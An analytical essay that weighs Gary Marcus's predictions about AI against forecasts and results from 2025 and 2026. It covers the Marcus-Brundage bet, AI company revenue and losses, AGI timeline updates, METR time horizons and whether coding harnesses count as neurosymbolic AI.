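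Unlike Musk, most short-timelines advocates did not predict that AI would surpass humans in 2025. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, has this happening during 2027. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. On questions about 2025, this half was about as accurate as the half with longer timelines.

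Marcus deserves more credit for his prediction about agents, because prominent people had predicted the opposite. Altman had written that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, expected them to start a labor revolution worth trillions of dollars. But the AI Futures Project, which published the best-known forecast of superintelligence within a few years, wrote in April 2025 that the year's agents would be "impressive in theory" and "in practice unreliable". Marcus's success therefore counts against Altman and Benioff, but not against that forecast.

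### Other forecasts for 2025

Several famous forecasts did badly. Taylor marked Musk's as "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to grade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is not a useful measure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades what it calls the loudest predictions, had settled five by September 2026. Musk's, Amodei's and Altman's had all missed, as had Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Such predictions are not a fair sample because, as Taylor noted, people who make striking near-term forecasts tend to expect a lot from AI.

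Forecasters who gave numbers did better, and their errors were more informative. The AI Futures Project concluded that the quantities it had forecast were progressing at about 65% of the speed predicted in its scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion. The group also lengthened its timelines during the year, a concession to people who had said that 2027 was too soon.

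The median forecast in Epoch AI's survey was almost exactly right on a set of very hard mathematics problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where the forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. The biggest surprise was the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which forecasters expected to reach $16 billion a year by December and which reached $30.4 billion.

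Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey and made a similar mistake. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. She said people usually do the reverse, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI is in practice. Part of her error may have come from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated figure for revenue at the end of 2024. Even with the right figure, though, many respondents would have guessed too low, because they assumed revenue would grow twofold to threefold in a year and it grew about 4.8-fold.

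Other forecasters made a large error in the opposite direction from Musk's by underestimating AI progress. The 2022 tournament included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and specialists in fields such as AI. The organizers asked them when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred.

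Marcus's list included no benchmark scores or revenue figures, so he could not get those wrong, and he could score very well even in a year when both rose quickly. His 16 out of 17 is therefore weak evidence for claim (c), that AI progress as a whole is stalling. One good year also doesn't establish who is right about the next ten. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term risks.

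### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's most precise commitment runs until the end of 2027. Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years and left in October 2024. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. Four are things they might expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel in the same way
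- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it

Two of the tasks require expertise: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. The remaining four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

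If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense, though both men said they wanted to make forecasts that people could check. Three of the tasks require prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries, and AI can't reach eight without doing at least one of those three. Early in 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

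In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He pointed out that AI still makes things up and does not write prize-worthy novels. That count is reasonable if solving a task means showing publicly and reliably that a system can do it. But the bet depends on what a panel of judges considers technically feasible at modest cost, for instance with $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work per task. Marcus and Brundage told the judges not to exclude a task merely because nobody had got around to it.

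By that standard, "approximately zero" looks most doubtful for the mathematical task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, the bettors agreed that the AI must correctly convert all 20 papers in a test covering different areas. The papers may rely only on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or close to them. In August 2026, Cotra reported in *Hurtling through 2026* that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions in the previous couple of months, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified.

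An AI that can produce a checkable proof of something nobody has proved before should usually be able to formalize a proof that someone else has written. Formalizing is a different task from finding a new proof, and this one requires a score of 20 out of 20, but the judges would have good reason to call it feasible or nearly so.

Litt had a separate bet with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who predicted that AI would produce number theory papers worthy of a top journal by 2030. Litt had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. A paper in a top journal usually falls well short of a Nobel-caliber discovery, and the judges would have to decide which mathematical results, if any, are "paradigm-shifting".

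The evidence on the other tasks is mixed. Taylor thought AI could perhaps already pass the reading task at the end of 2025. In games, Cotra reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June 2026, but the game is old and famous, and 50 hours is more than the bet allows. On Slay the Spire 2, a newer game, agents using software designed for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. Cotra also described AI agents' writing as poor, which makes a Pulitzer or an Oscar seem unlikely. The coding task requires 10,000 lines of bug-free code, which few human programmers can write.

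A fairer count for September 2026 might therefore be one to three tasks, with reading and formal proofs as the best candidates. That is more than Marcus allowed but far fewer than eight.

### Revenue, losses and valuations

The revenue growth that surprised forecasters in 2025 continued. Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. They showed revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. OpenAI's revenue, however, was $20 billion less than earlier projections, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

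Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Of this, $72.4 billion was non-cash charges for changes in the estimated value of financial instruments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. The remaining $8.3 billion is still about 51 cents for every dollar of revenue. The company had also made commitments of $441 billion, more than 13 times its annualized first-half revenue, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

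Marcus's prediction of modest or nonexistent profits has therefore held up well beyond 2025. By his account, Anthropic was the only company dependent on generative AI that had ever been demonstrably profitable, and only for a single quarter. But losses are weak evidence about the technology. A company whose product is improving quickly may lose money because it spends heavily on the next version, and competition may keep prices low enough that customers get most of the benefit. The rise in revenue is better evidence that customers find the models useful, and it is hard to reconcile with Marcus's description of the improvements in early 2025 as "mild". It doesn't show that the business will become profitable, since a company that sells below cost can also grow very fast.

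Marcus was wrong about investors, and he has said so more than once. At New Year 2025 he admitted being "flat out wrong" about them, because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. He then suggested that valuations could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose by two-thirds between April and October. At the end of 2025 he predicted that people would remember the year as the peak of the bubble, though he said valuations "may go up before they fall".

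In November 2026, Marcus (2026) conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected", but he thought the end might finally be near. Over six months, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by 29%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had fallen by 54%. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, and Marcus thought it would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. But $1.5 trillion is still three times what OpenAI was worth in October 2025, the year he had called the peak.

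## How did people who expected AGI soon answer, and what did 2026 change?

Many people who saw a substantial chance of AGI within a few years conceded part of the skeptics' case in 2025. At the start of the year, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, put the chance that AI would be able to do all of AI research and development by the start of 2029 at about 25%. He explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had lowered it to about 15% after GPT-5. His probability for the start of 2033 fell much less, from 50% to 45%.

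Greenblatt had thought the best models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Progress had been faster than the historical average, but he hadn't seen a very large jump, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. For AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, time horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he expected them to double about every 170.

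Forecasters on Metaculus began 2025 expecting strong AGI in July 2031 and later moved the date to November 2033, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). *AI 2027* added one to two years to its forecast after correcting its model, which had not accounted for improvements to AI getting harder to find.

Wiblin gave two main technical reasons for the change of mood. One was that reasoning skills generalized less than people had hoped. Models trained on mathematics and code became much better at both, but not at booking a flight or organizing an event. The other was the limits of inference scaling, which means giving models longer to think. He estimated that this accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models. Companies could increase thinking time from almost none to a minute, but the world did not have enough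 chips to increase it to 100 minutes for ordinary questions.

The first reason is close to Marcus's argument about distribution shift. But Wiblin concluded that companies would have to train models on each kind of task, which is slower than having skills carry over from other training but doesn't require symbols or innate concepts. The argument about thinking time concerns cost and chip supply, so it would apply even to a network that reasoned perfectly. Wiblin also pointed out that AI companies had repeatedly scaled one thing until the returns shrank and then found something else to scale. On that view, claim (b), diminishing returns, can be true of every method in turn while claim (c), a general stall, remains false.

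He later withdrew much of the argument about cost. In July, Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Redwood Research had found AI's costs on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. That was one analysis of one benchmark, but it weakened a leading reason for the longer timelines.

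### Eight to 15 years

Optimists mainly replied that Marcus's own forecast was not very distant. In an exchange on X in 2025, Marcus wrote that anyone who thought AGI was impossible was wrong, and anyone who thought it was imminent was "just as wrong". When Peter Wildeford asked about someone who thought it was four to 15 years away, Marcus answered, "8-15 and we might reach an agreement." He said four years seemed "awfully unlikely" because nobody was really addressing many of the core cognitive problems.

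Counted from 2025, Marcus's range runs from 2033 to 2040. The Metaculus date, after a year of growing pessimism, falls just inside it. Mowshowitz called Marcus's estimate highly reasonable and also "crazy soon". He argued that if the most important development in history is likely within 15 years, governments should be preparing for it aggressively, and nobody should cite the estimate as a reason to relax. He noted that readers of Marcus's New York Times essay would hardly have guessed that its author held this view, since the essay gave no date beyond 2027.

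Much of the conflict between "not imminent" and "soon" was therefore about what the words meant. Mowshowitz used "imminent" to mean years rather than decades, and by that definition Marcus thought AGI might well be imminent. Mowshowitz would also have bet heavily against AGI in 2027. His rough guess for when it would arrive, under a typical definition of AGI, was 2031.

They did disagree about the years in between. Greenblatt thought the difference between a median of six years and one of 15 mattered little in practice, but that the chance of AGI within three years mattered a lot. A government has reason to make emergency plans if it puts that chance at 15%, but may not if it puts it at 1%. Marcus never gave a number for those years. He also requires AGI to be as reliable as an ordinary computer, which is a stricter standard than most forecasters use, so he could put AGI later than they do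 while expecting much the same technology.

### The turn at the end of 2025

In October 2025, Marcus cited Andrej Karpathy's estimate that AGI was a decade away. Karpathy also said that month that AI agents were "slop" and did not work. In December he tried the newest coding agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." He compared the situation to someone handing around a "powerful alien tool" and causing an earthquake in the profession. He had reversed his view of coding agents, but he did not withdraw his estimate of a decade for AGI in the December statement.

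Wiblin attributed the change mostly to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November and many programmers used through the company's coding agent, Claude Code. He saw no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning and world models. The best explanation he had found was that more data, more compute and more reinforcement learning had made each step of a task less likely to fail. Because long tasks have many steps, a small improvement in each can turn an agent that usually fails into one worth using.

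METR measured a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes for Opus 4.5, about twice GPT-5's, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). By May 2026 the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, which showed that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

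Equal multiples on this scale are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive and the later growth more impressive.

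Mathematics advanced even more visibly. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin was impressed but did not change his timeline, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at a subject where computers can check answers. He was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more. The computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions that Cotra reported in August came soon afterward.

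### How far timelines moved back

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. It cited faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he now thought a horizon of one year, not three, would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the project's timelines only slightly.

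The large change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it said anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive of their forecasts from less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4%. They now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their probabilities that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

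These dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. Lifland and colleagues called the METR report the biggest influence on their forecast, and said they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors. In an update to its grading of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project noted that a preliminary analysis in July, using another of the group's measures, had put AI progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace. The forecast moved later in one year and much earlier in the next, which is a reason not to place great confidence in its current date.

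Still, others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast had done much to spread the pessimism of autumn 2025, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Wiblin had shortened his timeline by about a year in July.

But Wiblin also saw a very real chance that the process would take until the mid-2030s, and he noted that some people in the AI industry thought superintelligence was still 15, 20 or 25 years away. They disagreed partly because nobody had published good evidence on how much training AI in subjects with checkable answers, such as coding, improves it at messier work.

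METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of employees. An AI agent managing a real café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

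The writer Ramez Naam made the most direct challenge to the time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. If the horizon on real work at OpenAI doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the current benchmark estimate in about a year and a half. But Naam found that the horizon on real work was growing much more slowly than that, so the gap was widening. If he is right, the time horizons are a poor basis for predicting when AI will replace researchers.

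### Is Claude Code a victory for symbols?

Marcus accepted that the new coding agents were good. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written in April 2026 after Claude Code's source code had leaked, he used the title to describe Claude Code and claimed that the program supported his side. Claude Code is a harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model reads the task and proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a test. The harness carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops.

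Marcus described a 3,167-line file as the center of the program. Much of it is one IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, a structure he thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized at once. He argued that Anthropic had written explicit rules because an LLM is too erratic to trust where patterns have to be exactly right. He concluded that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

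Marcus has a reasonable point about the definition. If neurosymbolic AI means any system that combines a neural network with explicit code, Claude Code is neurosymbolic. A model with no tools could not edit a file or run a test. This also supports claim (a), since an agent that uses a harness is not the result of scaling alone.

The claim about cause is much weaker. Nobody building neural networks had to give up tools, because a network can learn to call a program just as it learns to write a sentence. Developers have also put rules around LLMs from early on. One reader who agreed with Marcus's post recalled that OpenAI had checked GPT-3's output for forbidden content by simple string matching. But if such rules were already in the systems Marcus criticized in 2022, they can't explain why agents improved so much at the end of 2025. The 486 branch points show that the program is complicated,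 but not how much worse Claude would do without them.

Claude Code was not new either. METR was already experimenting with it in April 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and saw no major improvement over its own harnesses. Anthropic kept developing the program afterward, so the timing alone doesn't settle the matter. Experiments could settle it by running one model in different harnesses and by running old and new models in the same harness.

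METR has done the first. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a very simple harness in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. To see how much of any difference could be due to chance, the researcher recalculated the time horizons on many random resamplings of the data. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them, which is almost a tie. GPT-5 did no better in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, than in one of METR's own harnesses, and Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of the resamplings.

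That result is hard to reconcile with the importance Marcus gave to the 486 branch points. The comparison is limited, though, because Claude Code is designed for programmers who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone, and METR's versions of both commercial harnesses were rough. ReAct is also a loop in ordinary code, so Marcus could call it neurosymbolic too. But if a few lines of code are enough, the elaborate symbolic code was not what made Opus 4.5 so useful.

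A different test gave a result more favorable to Marcus. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 99% with another harness, according to a post from the test's organizers reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). A harness can therefore make a large difference, but this would support Marcus's theory only if the harness helps by supplying rules for reasoning. It may also help just by letting a model keep its notes or see its options in a convenient form.

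The evidence comparing old and new models in the same harness is less clear. METR makes most of its measurements with two general-purpose harnesses, so the long rise in time horizons came largely without commercial products like Claude Code. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because METR ran GPT-5 in one harness and Opus 4.5 in the other, apparently the better choice for each. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 assigned at random. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight. The pilot measured how much a model helps a person on one task, not how well an agent works alone, but it suggests that a better model makes a large difference.

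Claude Mythos delivered about six months' worth of progress in three months, according to Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Wiblin attributed this to Anthropic training a much bigger model from scratch, rumored to be about five times the size of its predecessor. Progress then seemed to return to its earlier rate. If the rumor is right, larger pre-training runs were again producing visible gains a year after Marcus wrote that scaling had "run out".

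The mathematics results also count against the idea that explicit symbolic tools explain the progress of 2026. According to Wiblin, an ordinary language model solved the unit distance problem with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. Proof checkers have since verified many other AI proofs, but a program that checks a finished proof did not necessarily help find it.

Better models probably explain most of the improvement in coding agents, and harnesses explain some of it. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks was a large part of what made the models better, so the gains did not come only from making them bigger. Marcus was right that pure scaling did not produce Claude Code, but that doesn't show that symbolic code did.

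Marcus's response to GPT-6 Astra in September made the dispute harder to settle. On ARC-AGI-3, the model wrote compact notes recording the layout of a level and what each control did. Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product built symbolic world models, although he said the key question was how robust they were and complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. The notes support his view that explicit representations are useful. But he had also argued that LLMs lack such models and that developers would have to supply them. If Astra learned to write the notes in training, a neural network acquired the ability he thought engineers would need to add.

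The change also hasn't brought the reliability that Marcus expected from the combination. In October 2026, after agents had caused a series of incidents on real websites, Marcus (2026) compared the agents to cars with defective brakes in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*. He can reconcile this with his praise for Claude Code, because he had described neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point, with knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come. But this means that knowing a system is neurosymbolic is little help in judging whether to trust it.

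### What the 2022 essay said

In May 2026, Marcus complained on X that people misremembered *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The essay argued, Marcus (2026) wrote, that pure scaling of LLMs would not lead to AGI and that the field would need symbolic tools. He said it was not about revenue or "AI's potential upper limits". He also said that systems like Claude Code had now confirmed his argument, and that the substance of the essay was "100% correct".

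This is a fair account of the essay's main recommendation. In Nautilus, Marcus argued at length for hybrids of deep learning and symbols and wrote that he finally felt some optimism about AI, so he was not predicting a limit to the whole field. His broad definition of a hybrid also predates 2026, since he already counted Google Search and modern spell-checkers as mixtures of the two approaches in the essay. That is evidence against the charge that he changed the definition, but it also shows how little a system needs to qualify.

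His summary leaves out the parts of the essay that have aged worst. The essay criticized deep learning in general, not only LLMs, and predicted that it would prove "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI needs. It said deep learning was at its best where "stakes are low and perfect results optional", and suggested that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns. In a 2025 interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus proudly traced the phrase "diminishing returns" back to the essay. A year later, with AI agents and AI's mathematical abilities advancing quickly, he no longer mentioned diminishing returns.
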